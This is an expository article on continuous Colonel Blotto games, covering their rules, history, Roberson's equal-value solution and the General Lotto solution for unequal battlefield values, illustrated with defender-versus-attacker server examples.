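# Continuous Blotto games with unequal battlefields: general solutions and their use in security

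## What is a continuous Blotto game?

A Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model of conflict in which two players each divide a limited resource among several simultaneous contests. Neither player sees the other's plan in advance, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. The contests are called battlefields, after the game's military story, but *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) also lists election campaigns, drug research and advertising among the model's uses. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives an example from security, in which an industrial operator has fifteen intrusion sensors to protect twenty-five control loops from an attacker who is working out which gaps to exploit.

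The game is continuous when the players can divide the resource as finely as they like, as with money, time or computing power. In the discrete version, the resource comes in whole units, such as soldiers or patrol boats. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. The rules are simple, but researchers solved the game only gradually, through partial results, for players of unequal strength and battlefields of unequal value. An efficient method for approximating a solution at every ratio of budgets and every set of shared battlefield values did not appear until November 2026, in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026).

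### The rules

Two players compete over n battlefields. The stronger player has a budget of 1 and the weaker player a budget of b, where b is at most 1; dividing both budgets by the larger one puts any pair into this form. The players simultaneously choose a nonnegative bid for each battlefield, and each player's bids can total at most that player's budget. The higher bid on a battlefield wins its whole value, and equal bids split the value in half, even if both are zero. A player's payoff is the sum of the values won. The values v_1 to v_n are scaled to sum to 1, so the payoff is the player's share of the total value.

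Resources left over at the end are worth nothing, which Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, call "use-it-or-lose-it". A player therefore never gains by holding back, since adding the remainder to any battlefield cannot lower the payoff. Players also get no refund on battlefields they lose.

Suppose three battlefields are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the stronger player has a budget of 1 while the weaker has 0.8. The stronger player bids 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in proportion to value. The weaker player skips the most valuable battlefield and bids 0, 0.45 and 0.35. Each player then wins half the total value. The weaker player could have won the same two battlefields with bids of 0.301 and 0.201, because the size of a winning margin doesn't affect the payoff. Each player therefore tries to win battlefields by small margins and lose the others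 by large ones.

### Why a fixed plan fails

With equal budgets and three battlefields of equal value, the natural plan of an even split, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), loses two battlefields to (1/2, 1/2, 0). That allocation loses two to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which loses two to (1/3, 0, 2/3), and so on without end.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that no pair of fixed plans is stable when the players have equal budgets and there are more than two battlefields of equal value. Whatever plan one player fixes, the opponent can copy it except on one battlefield where it spends something, bid nothing there, and spread the saving evenly over the others. The opponent then wins every battlefield but one. The loser would then do better by copying the winner's plan, which ties every battlefield and earns half the total value.

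Fixed plans are enough in some lopsided games, such as when the stronger player can outbid the weaker player's entire budget on every battlefield at once. In other games, a player has to be unpredictable.

### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and the value of the game

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete allocations, from which the player draws one. The opponent may know the distribution but cannot know the draw.

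When there are three equal battlefields and the players have equal budgets, one good mixed strategy is to draw a number t at random between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The player then assigns the amounts t, 1/3 + t and 2/3 − 2t, which always sum to 1, to the three battlefields in random order.

This works because the bid on each battlefield is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 2/3. The bid is t, 1/3 + t or 2/3 − 2t, each with probability 1/3. The first is spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, the second from 1/3 to 2/3, and the third from 0 to 2/3. An opposing bid of y therefore wins the battlefield with probability 3y/2, or with certainty once y reaches 2/3. An opponent whose three bids sum to 1 thus wins at most 3/2 battlefields on average, out of three. The even split wins each battlefield with probability 1/2, and the plan (1/2, 1/2, 0) wins with probabilities 3/4, 3/4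 and 0, so both average exactly 3/2. Putting everything on one battlefield does worse, with a single win, because the amount above 2/3 is wasted. *Distributive politics* (Laslier and Picard, 2000) uses the same reasoning for any number n of equal battlefields, where the uniform bids run from 0 to 2/n.

If both players use such a strategy, neither can gain by changing alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

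When the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, their payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is called constant-sum. The highest payoff the stronger player can guarantee then equals the lowest payoff to which the weaker player can limit the stronger one. This amount is the value of the game, and the stronger player receives it in every equilibrium. In the example it is 1/2. Paarporn and Marden call an equilibrium strategy a security strategy because its guarantee holds against every possible opponent, including one who is irrational or has discovered the probabilities. A defender can therefore use one without guessing what the attacker will do.

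Proving that equilibria exist is harder than it may appear from this account. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, the classical result behind the value, is simplest for games with finitely many plans, but here the plans form a continuum and payoffs jump at ties. If an opponent is certain to bid 0.3 on a battlefield, any higher bid wins, and a lower winning bid leaves more for the other battlefields. There is no lowest winning bid, so a best reply may not exist. Laslier and Picard avoided the difficulty by giving an explicit optimal strategy. Others have used general theorems on discontinuous games, but Bichler and Ghosh point out that the conditions of those theorems can fail for Blotto, and they prove the minimax equality directly. Their algorithm computes an ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

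The rule for ties can matter for the same reason. Kovenock and Roberson find that it makes no difference in most of the cases they study, but when the budgets are unequal enough, an exact equilibrium exists only if the rule is chosen carefully.

### Marginal and joint distributions

Most of the theory of the game depends on distinguishing a strategy's marginal distributions from its joint distribution. The marginal distribution for a battlefield is the distribution of the bid on that battlefield alone. For the strategy built from t, all three marginals are uniform from 0 to 2/3. The joint distribution describes how the bids occur together, including the fact that a draw of t = 0.1 produces bids of 0.1, 0.43 and 0.47 in the same allocation.

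Expected payoffs depend only on the marginals. A payoff is a sum over battlefields, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the terms depend on one another. Write F_i(s) for the probability that the opponent bids at most s on battlefield i. Leaving ties aside, a player who bids x_1 to x_n expects to win

v_1 F_1(x_1) + v_2 F_2(x_2) + … + v_n F_n(x_n).

This expression does not depend on how the opponent's bids on different battlefields are related. Two strategies with the same marginals therefore do equally well against every opponent, even if they combine bids across battlefields in very different ways.

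The budget, by contrast, restricts the joint distribution. Suppose a player kept the uniform marginals of the example but drew the three bids independently. The expected payoff would not change, but although the total would still average 1, it would exceed the budget in half of the draws. Since the total must average 1 and may never exceed 1, it has to equal 1 on every draw. A high bid on one battlefield must therefore come with lower bids elsewhere. In the example, the bid 2/3 − 2t falls by as much as the other two together rise.

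A coupling joins prescribed marginals into one distribution over complete allocations, and it is feasible if every allocation drawn from it stays within the budget. In *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*, Roberson splits solving a Blotto game into two steps: finding marginals that no opponent can exploit, then finding a feasible coupling for them. The first step alone amounts to solving the General Lotto game, a much easier game in which the budget has to hold only on average.

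The second task is sometimes impossible. A player with a budget of 0.5 cannot use marginals that require occasional bids of 0.8 on one battlefield, even if the payoff would be high. That player needs different marginals, and no General Lotto formula gives them.

### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

Writers on Blotto games use "asymmetric" for at least three different departures from the simplest case, and it is often unclear from a paper's title which one they mean.

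The players may have unequal budgets, as a national agency and a small criminal group would, in which case b is less than 1.

The battlefields may have unequal common values, meaning that some are worth more than others but both players agree on what each is worth. For example, a substation that feeds a city is worth more to both the defender and the saboteur than one that feeds a village. The game remains constant-sum.

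The values may also be player-specific, meaning the two sides value the same battlefield differently. A hospital may care most about keeping its scheduling system running, while a thief cares most about the billing records. The game is then not constant-sum. If one player values two battlefields at 0.9 and 0.1 and the other values them at 0.1 and 0.9, each can win its favourite and the payoffs add up to 1.8. The argument that the game has a single value therefore no longer applies, and Kovenock and Roberson found games of this kind with several equilibria that give the players different payoffs.

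Papers on Blotto games use "symmetric" and "asymmetric" in different ways. Thomas's *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* studies the case where budgets are equal and battlefield values are unequal but the same for both players. Oliver Gross had treated the same case in 1950 in *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, where "symmetric" refers to the budgets. Kovenock and Roberson call values "heterogeneous" if they differ across battlefields and "asymmetric" only if they differ between players. In *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*, Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu (2017) use "asymmetric" for a version in which a player's bids may never decrease from one battlefield to the next.

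Games that combine these departures are harder to solve. Unequal budgets and unequal common values are each manageable alone but much harder together.

### From Borel to 1950

Borel's 1921 paper was the first in game theory to describe pure strategies, meaning fixed plans, and mixed strategies. Paarporn and Marden also credit it with a solution for equal budgets and three equal battlefields, but this seems to be a mistake. Kovenock and Roberson state that Borel introduced the game in that paper as an example and left it unsolved. The solutions came from a probability course that Borel taught in Paris in 1936–37, which Jean Ville edited for publication in 1938. Laslier and Picard note that the 1938 volume contains two solutions, one based on a disk and the other on a hexagon.

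The name and the story date from June 1950, when Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, wrote a research memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND. Their Colonel Blotto and an enemy attack a set of hills of different value, each with forces that they can divide at will. Gross extended the work in a supplement the same year. By the end of 1950 the solved cases were these, all with common values:

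| Source | Battlefields | Budgets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borel and Ville, 1938 | 3 | equal | equal |
| Gross and Wagner, 1950 | 2 | any | any |
| Gross and Wagner, 1950 | 3 | equal | any |
| Gross and Wagner, 1950 | 3 or more | equal | equal |
| Gross, 1950 | 3 or more | equal | any |

Gross and Wagner solved the game geometrically for three battlefields of unequal value. Blotto draws a triangle with sides of length v_1, v_2 and v_3, inscribes a circle in it, and raises a hemisphere over the circle. Blotto then picks a point at random on the hemisphere's surface and projects it straight down into the triangle. Lines from the projected point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, one on each side, and Blotto divides the budget in proportion to their areas. By a well-known property of the sphere, the distance from the projected point to each side is uniform between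 zero and the diameter of the circle, so the bid on battlefield i is uniform between 0 and 2v_i. If one value is at least as large as the other two together, no proper triangle exists, and Blotto sends the whole budget to that battlefield.

For three equal battlefields, they also replaced Borel's hexagon with six smaller hexagons, then each of those with six smaller ones, and so on. The resulting "snowflakes" can cover an arbitrarily small part of the space of allocations and still have the same uniform marginals.

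Gross's supplement extended the triangle construction to more battlefields. As Kovenock and Roberson describe the method, it sorts the battlefields into three groups, uses the total value of each group as the length of one side, and splits each group's share of the resources among its battlefields in proportion to their value. Rinott, Scarsini and Yu (2012) report in *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* that Gross assumed all battlefields had equal value. That seems unlikely, because the construction would then hardly need a triangle with unequal sides, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues also list the result as covering unequal values.

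Every solution in the table for three or more battlefields requires equal budgets. That restriction remained for more than half a century, until Roberson removed it in 2006 for battlefields of equal value.

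## What did Roberson solve in 2006?

In *The Colonel Blotto game* (2006), Brian Roberson solved the game for three or more battlefields of equal value and any pair of budgets. Each of the n battlefields is worth 1/n, so a player's payoff is the fraction of battlefields won. Gross and Wagner had already dealt with two battlefields, where a player who spends the whole budget chooses one bid and the other is whatever remains. With three or more, the bids can vary together in many more ways.

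Roberson did not solve the game for battlefields of unequal value, so a defender with one crucial server and nine minor ones cannot use the formulas below to choose an allocation. In 2022, *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* still described the known equilibria for more than two battlefields as limited to equal values, or to values so restricted that the case is essentially the same. That description omits the 1950 solutions for equal budgets. Despite the limits of Roberson's result, Paarporn and Marden credit it with starting a wave of applied research on cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and economic competition.

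The form of the solution depends on how b, the weaker player's budget, compares with 1/n, 1/(n−1) and 2/n. Kovenock and Roberson (2008) set out all the cases together in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*. The table gives the weaker player's share of the total value, and the stronger player gets the rest.

| Weaker player's budget b | Weaker player's share | Example with ten battlefields |
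|---|---|---|
| above 2/n, up to 1 | b/2 | 0.25 at b = 0.5 |
| from 1/(n−1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²b) | 0.067 at b = 0.15 |
| between 1/n and 1/(n−1) | (2m − 2)/(mn²) | 0.015 at b = 0.108 |
| at most 1/n | 0 | 0 at b = 0.1 |

Here m is b/(1 − (n−1)b), rounded up to a whole number. When there are many battlefields, the formula b/2 applies in almost every case. With a hundred battlefields it holds for every b above 0.02, but with three it holds only for b above 2/3.

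### Budgets above 2/n

With ten battlefields and b = 0.5, the stronger player's bid on each battlefield is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.2. The weaker player bids nothing on a given battlefield half the time and otherwise bids the way the stronger player does. For general n and b, the stronger player's bids are uniform from 0 to 2/n. The weaker player bids zero with probability 1 − b and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range.

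Neither player can gain by changing strategy. Against the stronger player, a bid of x up to 0.2 wins with probability 5x. The weaker player's bids total 0.5, so it wins 2.5 battlefields on average however it divides them within that limit. Bids above 0.2 waste resources. Against the weaker player, any positive bid of y up to 0.2 wins with probability 0.5 + 2.5y. Ten such bids that total 1 win 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 battlefields on average, however the stronger player divides its resources among them.

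The weaker player's share is b/2 because it attacks a fraction b of the battlefields and, on those, bids just as the stronger player does, so it wins half of them. It has to give up the others because the stronger player could easily exploit a budget spread over all ten. For example, if the weaker player bid uniformly from 0 to 0.1 on every battlefield, the stronger player could bid 0.1 everywhere, using exactly its budget of 1, and win everything.

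Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call the weaker player's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger player's "stochastic complete coverage", since the stronger player bids on every battlefield but varies the amounts. They note that the guerrilla pattern depends on the rule that the higher bid always wins. In a version that Friedman solved in 1958, a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of the two bids there, and neither player randomizes. If the battlefields have equal values, both players divide their budgets evenly, and the weaker player wins b/(1 + b) of the total value on average. At b = 0.5 that is a third, compared with a quarter when the higher bid always wins.

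### How the auction argument produces the marginals

Roberson first found the marginals. Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, describe this step informally while studying a related game in which unspent resources keep their value.

A unit spent on one battlefield is unavailable for the others, so each player acts as if resources had a price, even though leftovers are worthless. Call the price λ. For each battlefield, the player then wants a bid x that makes

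(1/n)F(x) − λx

as large as possible, where F(x) is the probability that the opponent bids at most x there. A player who randomizes over a range of bids must find them all equally good, so this expression has to be constant over the range. That requires F to rise in a straight line with slope nλ, which means that the opponent's bids are uniform.

The same condition appears in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder takes the prize but every bidder pays their bid. A battlefield is like a prize worth 1/(nλ) to the player. Economists already knew the equilibrium for two bidders. If the prize is worth v to one bidder and a larger amount V to the other, the bidder with the higher value bids uniformly between 0 and v. The bidder with the lower value does the same with probability v/V and otherwise bids zero.

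The budgets then determine v and V. The stronger player bids v/2 on average on each of n battlefields, and these bids must add up to its budget of 1, so v = 2/n. The weaker player bids v/V times as much on average, and its bids must add up to b, so v/V = b and V = 2/(nb). With ten battlefields and b = 0.5, each battlefield is like a prize worth 0.2 to the weaker player and 0.4 to the stronger one.

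The marginal value of budget is 1/2 for the weaker player and b/2 for the stronger player, so when b = 0.5, a small addition to the budget is worth twice as much to the weaker player. The prize is worth less to the weaker player because its resources are scarcer, and bidding in one place reduces its expected winnings elsewhere by more.

This argument treats each battlefield as a separate auction, so Roberson also had to prove that the resulting bids can fit within a fixed budget. In their 2008 paper, Kovenock and Roberson describe this step as a major part of the proof.

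### Turning marginals into complete allocations

With ten battlefields and b = 0.5, the stronger player can build a suitable coupling by sorting the battlefields into five random pairs. For each pair, it draws a number t uniformly from 0 to 0.2, then bids t on one battlefield and 0.2 − t on the other. Each bid is uniform from 0 to 0.2, and each pair of bids sums to 0.2, so the whole allocation sums to exactly 1.

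The weaker player picks five battlefields at random and leaves the other five empty. On two of the chosen battlefields it bids t and 0.2 − t, as above, for a total of 0.2. On the other three it can use a smaller version of the strategy for three equal battlefields from the previous section. It draws s uniformly from 0 to 0.1 and bids s, 0.1 + s and 0.2 − 2s in random order, for a total of 0.3. If t = 0.07 and s = 0.04, for example, the bids are 0.07, 0.13, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.12, which add up to 0.5.

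This example works because its numbers are convenient. The weaker player attacks nb battlefields on average, and nb is often not a whole number. At b = 0.55 the average is 5.5, so the player has to attack more battlefields in some draws than in others. The bids total 0.55 in every draw, so they must be smaller on average when there are more of them. Yet across all draws, the positive bids on each battlefield must be uniform from 0 to 0.2. Roberson proved that, throughout this range, both players have joint distributions that give the right marginals and spend the budget exactly in every draw. The proof describes these joint distributions with functions called copulas.

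These marginals are also the only possible ones in equilibrium when b is above 2/n, so every equilibrium strategy is some coupling of them.

### Budgets from 1/(n−1) to 2/n

Under the formulas for larger budgets, the weaker player sometimes bids almost 2/n. With ten battlefields, these bids can approach 0.2, which is more than the total budget of a player with 0.15.

In their 2015 paper, Kovenock and Roberson explain the limit by the number of battlefields the weaker player attacks. As b falls, the weaker player concentrates on smaller random groups, from five battlefields at b = 0.5 to two at b = 0.2. Attacking fewer than two is not useful. At b = 0.15, if the weaker player always put its whole budget on one random battlefield, the stronger player could bid 0.15 on six of the ten and win any ties. The attack would then succeed four times in ten, giving the weaker player a share of only 0.04.

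So the weaker player keeps attacking two battlefields at a time. It picks a pair at random, draws t uniformly from 0 to 0.15, and bids t on one and 0.15 − t on the other. Its bid on any given battlefield is therefore zero with probability 0.8 and otherwise uniform from 0 to 0.15. With n battlefields, the probability of a zero bid is 1 − 2/n, and positive bids are uniform from 0 to b.

When there are 10 battlefields and the weaker player's budget is 0.15, the stronger player bids exactly 0.15 on a given battlefield with probability 1/3, and otherwise bids uniformly from 0 to 0.15. A bid of 0.15 makes the battlefield safe because it equals the weaker player's entire budget. In general, with n battlefields and a weaker player's budget of b, the stronger player bids b with probability 2/(nb) − 1 and otherwise bids uniformly from 0 to b. With 10 battlefields, the probability of bidding b is zero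 at b = 0.2 and grows as b shrinks, reaching 0.8 at b = 1/9.

Against this strategy, a bid of x below 0.15 wins with probability x/0.225. Two bids that total 0.15 therefore win two thirds of a battlefield on average, which is a share of 0.067. Put another way, the weaker player wins each battlefield it attacks with probability 1 − 1/(nb), here 1/3. Two attacks on battlefields worth 1/n each then give the formula

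(2/n)(1 − 1/(nb)) = 2/n − 2/(n²b).

The weaker player would get b/2, or 0.075, if its budget had to hold only on average, as in the General Lotto game. The fixed budget reduces that payoff by about a ninth. Near b = 0.15, another 0.01 of budget adds almost 0.009 to the weaker player's payoff, compared with 0.005 anywhere above b = 0.2.

The stronger player's bids must again add up to exactly its budget. This is simplest when b = 0.125, where it bids 0.125 on each battlefield with probability 0.6. It can bid 0.125 on six random battlefields, sort the other four into two pairs, and divide 0.125 at random within each pair, for a total of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. At b = 0.15, the number of battlefields that receive a bid of 0.15 must average three and a third, so it has to vary from draw to draw. Roberson proved that a suitable coupling exists in this case too.

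Ties need a special rule in this range. If equal bids split a battlefield's value as usual, the weaker player could bid its whole 0.15 on one battlefield and win half the value whenever the stronger player also bid 0.15 there. The stronger player would then want to bid just above 0.15, and again there is no lowest winning bid. Kovenock and Roberson therefore let the player with the larger budget win ties. They note that the tie rule makes no difference when b is at least 2/n, and that a range of other rules would produce similar results when b is smaller.

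### Budgets below 1/(n−1)

With ten battlefields and b below 1/9, the stronger player can bid b on nine battlefields and have resources left for the tenth. Bids above b achieve nothing, so it can no longer leave a battlefield empty without wasting resources elsewhere. Roberson and Kvasov point out that uniform bids starting at zero can therefore no longer exhaust the stronger player's budget, so the marginals have to change again.

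Suppose b = 0.105 and the stronger player bids 0.105 on nine battlefields, leaving 0.055 for the tenth. The weaker player cannot bid more than 0.055 on two battlefields at once, so it does best to bid everything on one battlefield chosen at random. It has a one in ten chance of picking the battlefield with the lower bid, which is worth a tenth of the total value, so its expected share is 0.01.

At b = 0.108, a random weak spot is no longer good enough. The stronger player would have only 0.028 left for it, and the weaker player could bid 0.036 on three battlefields at once and triple its chance of hitting it. In the equilibrium that Roberson constructed, the stronger player bids 0.108 on eight random battlefields and divides the remaining 0.136 between the other two. It chooses with equal probability among four divisions, which are roughly

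- 0.108 and 0.028
- 0.081 and 0.055
- 0.055 and 0.081
- 0.028 and 0.108.

The weaker player picks two battlefields at random and bids nothing on the other eight. It divides its budget between the two in multiples of a third, so one gets 0, 0.036, 0.072 or 0.108 with equal probability and the other gets the rest. Each third of the budget adds 0.05 to the expected number of battlefields the player wins, so it wins 0.15 battlefields on average whichever split it draws, or a 0.015 share of the ten.

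In the table, m is the number of divisions, here four. It is the weaker player's budget divided by what the stronger player has left after covering n − 1 battlefields, rounded up. Because m is a whole number, the weaker player's share rises in steps. With ten battlefields, the share is 0.01 for every b from just above 0.1 to about 0.105, so additional resources within that interval do not help the weaker player. The steps become smaller and more frequent as b approaches 1/9, where the share reaches 0.02 and the formula for larger budgets begins to apply.

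In Roberson's strategies for this range, each player picks n − 2 battlefields at random and makes the same bid on all of them, zero for the weaker player and b for the stronger. Each player then randomizes its bids on the remaining two. With ten battlefields, there are 45 equally likely pairs, so every battlefield is treated alike. Roberson and Kvasov use the same design in their related game, but spread some of the probability along line segments instead of a few separate points.

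When b is at most 1/n, the stronger player can bid b on every battlefield and win them all. At exactly b = 1/n, this requires the stronger player to win ties. The weaker player's share drops abruptly to zero when b falls to 1/n. With ten battlefields, it drops from 0.01 to zero at b = 0.1.

### What Roberson corrected in 2010

Roberson's *Errata* (2010) made two corrections to the published theorems. One fixed a typographical error that grouped the case b = 2/n with the larger budgets instead of with the range from 1/(n−1) to 2/n. The payoffs do not change, because both formulas give 1/n at b = 2/n.

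The other correction is to the original theorem's claim that both players' equilibrium marginals are unique when b is between 1/(n−1) and 2/n. The claim holds for the weaker player, but its proof fails for the stronger player. The stronger player's marginals described above are therefore sufficient for an equilibrium but may not be necessary.

The proof relied on the idea that a player cannot bid one particular amount with positive probability, because the opponent would exploit it by bidding slightly more. Roberson and Kvasov show with an example that this can fail once b is as low as 2/n. With ten battlefields and b = 0.2, suppose the stronger player bids 0.1 on every battlefield with probability 0.8, and otherwise uses its usual uniform strategy. The weaker player cannot exploit the repeated bid of 0.1, because beating it on two battlefields would take more than 0.2. It can win only one,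 which is what it wins on average against the uniform strategy. Above b = 0.2, the weaker player could beat 0.1 on two battlefields, so the example no longer works.

The correction does not change any share in the table, because the game is constant-sum. But it matters to anyone who takes the theorem from a source written before 2010. For example, the 2008 summary by Kovenock and Roberson describes the stronger player's marginals in this range as unique.

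## How much should each side commit to battlefields of unequal value?

A defender with ten equally important servers can use Roberson's formulas. Suppose instead that one crucial server holds 0.28 of the total value, nine minor ones hold 0.08 each, and the attacker's budget is 0.6 of the defender's. The defender should presumably spend more on the crucial server, but Roberson's formulas do not give the amount. The attacker has to decide whether to fight over that server or attack the minor ones. Both questions have exact answers in the General Lotto game, where each player has to stay within budget only on average.

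### A budget that holds on average

The General Lotto game has the same rules as Blotto, except that a player's random allocations must stay within the budget on average rather than in every draw. A defender with a budget of 1 could commit 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) introduced the name and solved a version in which all bids are whole numbers.

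Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, return to a problem they solved in 1980. Two gamblers each start with one unit of capital and try to finish with more money than the other. Each may exchange the unit for any fair gamble, meaning any random amount that averages at most 1. Both do best by choosing a gamble that pays an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. This problem is a General Lotto game with a single battlefield, though it predates that name.

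In some contests, it is realistic to limit only average spending, as the General Lotto game does. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) models an election in which each candidate draws a separate offer for every voter from a distribution with a mean of 1. With millions of voters, the average offer is almost exactly 1, so the candidate stays within budget without coordinating the offers. A defender who draws separate allocations for ten servers can easily go over budget, so for security problems the General Lotto game is mostly a step towards solving the Blotto game.

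The General Lotto game simplifies the problem by removing the joint distribution. In both the Blotto and Lotto games, a player's expected payoff depends only on the marginals. In the Lotto game the budget constraint does too, because it limits only the average total, which is the sum of the average bids. A player therefore only has to choose one distribution for each battlefield, and can draw the bids independently or link them in any way.

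### One price, many auctions

The solution starts, like Roberson's for equal battlefields, by subtracting an amount λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, from a side's payoff for each unit of resource it uses. This controls only the average amount used, whereas a Blotto budget limits every draw. In the General Lotto game the budget applies only on average, so the multiplier can replace it completely.

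With unequal values, a player who bids x on battlefield i expects a net gain of

v_i F_i(x) − λx,

where F_i(x) is again the probability that the opponent bids at most x there. Dividing by λ turns this into the expected profit from an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids, for a prize worth v_i/λ. Kovenock and Roberson solve the General Lotto game by finding the equilibrium of one such auction on every battlefield and then working out the two players' prices.

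### Why the bids in an all-pay auction are uniform

Suppose the prize is worth L to one bidder and a larger amount H to the other. Neither can favour a particular positive bid, because the rival would gain by bidding slightly more. Both must therefore spread their bids over a range, and the two ranges must have the same maximum, since bidding above the rival's maximum wastes money.

The low-value bidder never bids more than L, because even a certain win would then cost more than the prize is worth. The high-value bidder can therefore win almost surely for about L and make a profit of H − L. Every bid the high-value bidder uses must earn at least that much, including bids close to zero. A bid close to zero can be profitable only if it sometimes wins, so the low-value bidder must sometimes bid nothing.

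A bid of zero earns nothing. The low-value bidder uses that bid, so all of its other bids must also earn nothing on average. If the high-value bidder bids at most x with probability F(x), this means that

L × F(x) − x = 0,

or F(x) = x/L. The high-value bidder's bids are uniform from 0 to L.

The high-value bidder, in turn, must earn H − L from every bid in the range. If G(x) is the probability that the low-value bidder bids at most x, then

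H × G(x) − x = H − L,

which gives G(x) = (1 − L/H) + x/H. At x = 0 this equals 1 − L/H, the probability that the low-value bidder bids zero. From there it rises in a straight line to 1 at x = L, so the positive bids are also uniform from 0 to L.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues explain the uniform shape informally, without using auctions. A player with a limited budget judges a bid by its chance of winning per unit spent. If the opponent's bids were not uniform, some amounts would offer a better chance per unit than others, and the player would bid those amounts more often.

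### Finding the two prices

Let λ_S and λ_W be the marginal value of budget to the stronger and weaker players. Battlefield i is then a prize worth v_i/λ_S to the stronger player and v_i/λ_W to the weaker one. λ_W must be at least λ_S. Otherwise the weaker player would be the high-value bidder on every battlefield and would spend more in total than the stronger player, which its smaller budget does not allow.

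The stronger player is therefore the high-value bidder on every battlefield, and its bid on battlefield i is uniformly distributed between 0 and v_i/λ_W. The average bid there is v_i/(2λ_W), and since the values sum to 1, the average total is 1/(2λ_W). This must equal the budget of 1, so λ_W = 1/2 and the bids range from 0 to 2v_i.

The weaker player makes a positive bid with probability L/H, which here is λ_S/λ_W. Its positive bids have the same distribution as the stronger player's, so it spends a fraction λ_S/λ_W of what the stronger player spends. That fraction must equal b, which gives λ_S = b/2. The solution is then:

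- The stronger player's bid on battlefield i is uniform from 0 to 2v_i.
- The weaker player bids zero on battlefield i with probability 1 − b, and otherwise bids uniformly from 0 to 2v_i.

The defender is the stronger player on the servers and b is 0.6, so the attacker leaves each server alone 40% of the time.

| Target | Value | Range of bids | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
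| Crucial server | 0.28 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.168 |
| Each minor server | 0.08 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.048 |

Several people derived these formulas or similar ones. With a single battlefield worth 1, the formulas reduce to Bell and Cover's solution for gamblers with unequal capital. Alan Washburn's *Blotto Politics* (2013) allowed unequal values, in election games where American states have different numbers of electoral votes. Kovenock and Roberson's analysis also covers battlefields that the two players value differently, for which the two prices are harder to find and may not be unique.

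### Why neither player can do better

The solution can be checked without any auctions. Bichler and Ghosh do so with two short bounds, one for each player.

Suppose the weaker player bids y on battlefield i. The stronger player's bid there is uniform from 0 to 2v_i, so y wins with probability at most y/(2v_i). Its expected gain is at most

v_i × y/(2v_i) = y/2.

Each unit of resource earns the weaker player at most half a unit of value, whatever the battlefield is worth, so an allocation of at most b units cannot earn more than b/2.

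Now suppose the stronger player makes a positive bid of x on battlefield i. It wins for certain when the weaker player bids zero, which happens with probability 1 − b. Otherwise it wins with probability at most x/(2v_i). Its expected gain is therefore at most

(1 − b)v_i + bx/2.

A bid of zero earns less than this, because it only ties when the weaker player also bids zero. The total over all battlefields is at most (1 − b) + b/2, so the stronger player can earn at most 1 − b/2 from any allocation that totals 1 or less.

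The two limits add up to 1, and so do the players' payoffs. When the two strategies are played against each other, each player therefore gets exactly its limit, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Letting some draws go over budget does not help either, because both limits are linear in spending, so they also apply to average spending.

In the server example, the attacker gets 0.3 and the defender 0.7. Against this defender, the attacker could also bid 0.56 on the crucial server and 0.04 on one minor server, for the same expected gain of 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.3. But if the attacker did this regularly, the defender could easily exploit it by conceding the crucial server and holding the other nine with very small bids.

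### Spending in proportion to value

On average, the stronger player bids v_i on battlefield i and the weaker player bids bv_i. Both players divide their resources in proportion to value, so each commits 3.5 times as much on average to the crucial server as to a minor one, because it is worth 3.5 times as much.

Only the averages follow this rule. If a defender bid exactly 0.28 on the crucial server and 0.08 on each of the others, the attacker could bid slightly more than 0.08 on seven minor servers and take 0.56 of the total value. In general, an attacker who knows that the defender's bids equal the values can win any group of targets worth less than b by bidding slightly more than each target's value. By randomizing around the same averages, the defender limits the attacker's expected share of the value to b/2.

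### Abandoning valuable and minor targets equally often

The weaker player bids zero on each battlefield with the same probability, 1 − b, whatever the battlefield is worth. A small attacker is therefore as likely to contest the crucial server as a minor one, rather than saving everything for the crucial server or leaving it to the defender and picking off the minor ones.

The probability of bidding zero is the same on every battlefield because it depends only on how many times more the battlefield is worth to the stronger player than to the weaker one. That ratio is always λ_W/λ_S = 1/b, because the players agree on the values and differ only in their budget multipliers, λ_W and λ_S. If they disagreed about the values, the probability would vary from one battlefield to the next.

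If the attacker concentrated on the crucial server and the defender knew this, the defender could hold the nine minor servers with tiny bids and put nearly all of its budget on the crucial one. The attacker would then win the crucial server at most 30% of the time, and its share would fall from 0.3 to about 0.084.

Sahuguet and Persico (2006), in *Campaign spending regulation in a model of redistributive politics*, found the same pattern in elections. The party that voters regard as weaker has more reason to court a favoured minority and offer other voters nothing.

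### Payoffs that depend only on the budgets

The players' shares, b/2 and 1 − b/2, do not depend on the number of battlefields or their values. If the defender moved some of the crucial server's functions to other machines until all ten were worth 0.1, both sides would change their bids, but the attacker would still win 0.3 of the total value. The attacker's chance of winning each server is also 0.3, whatever its value.

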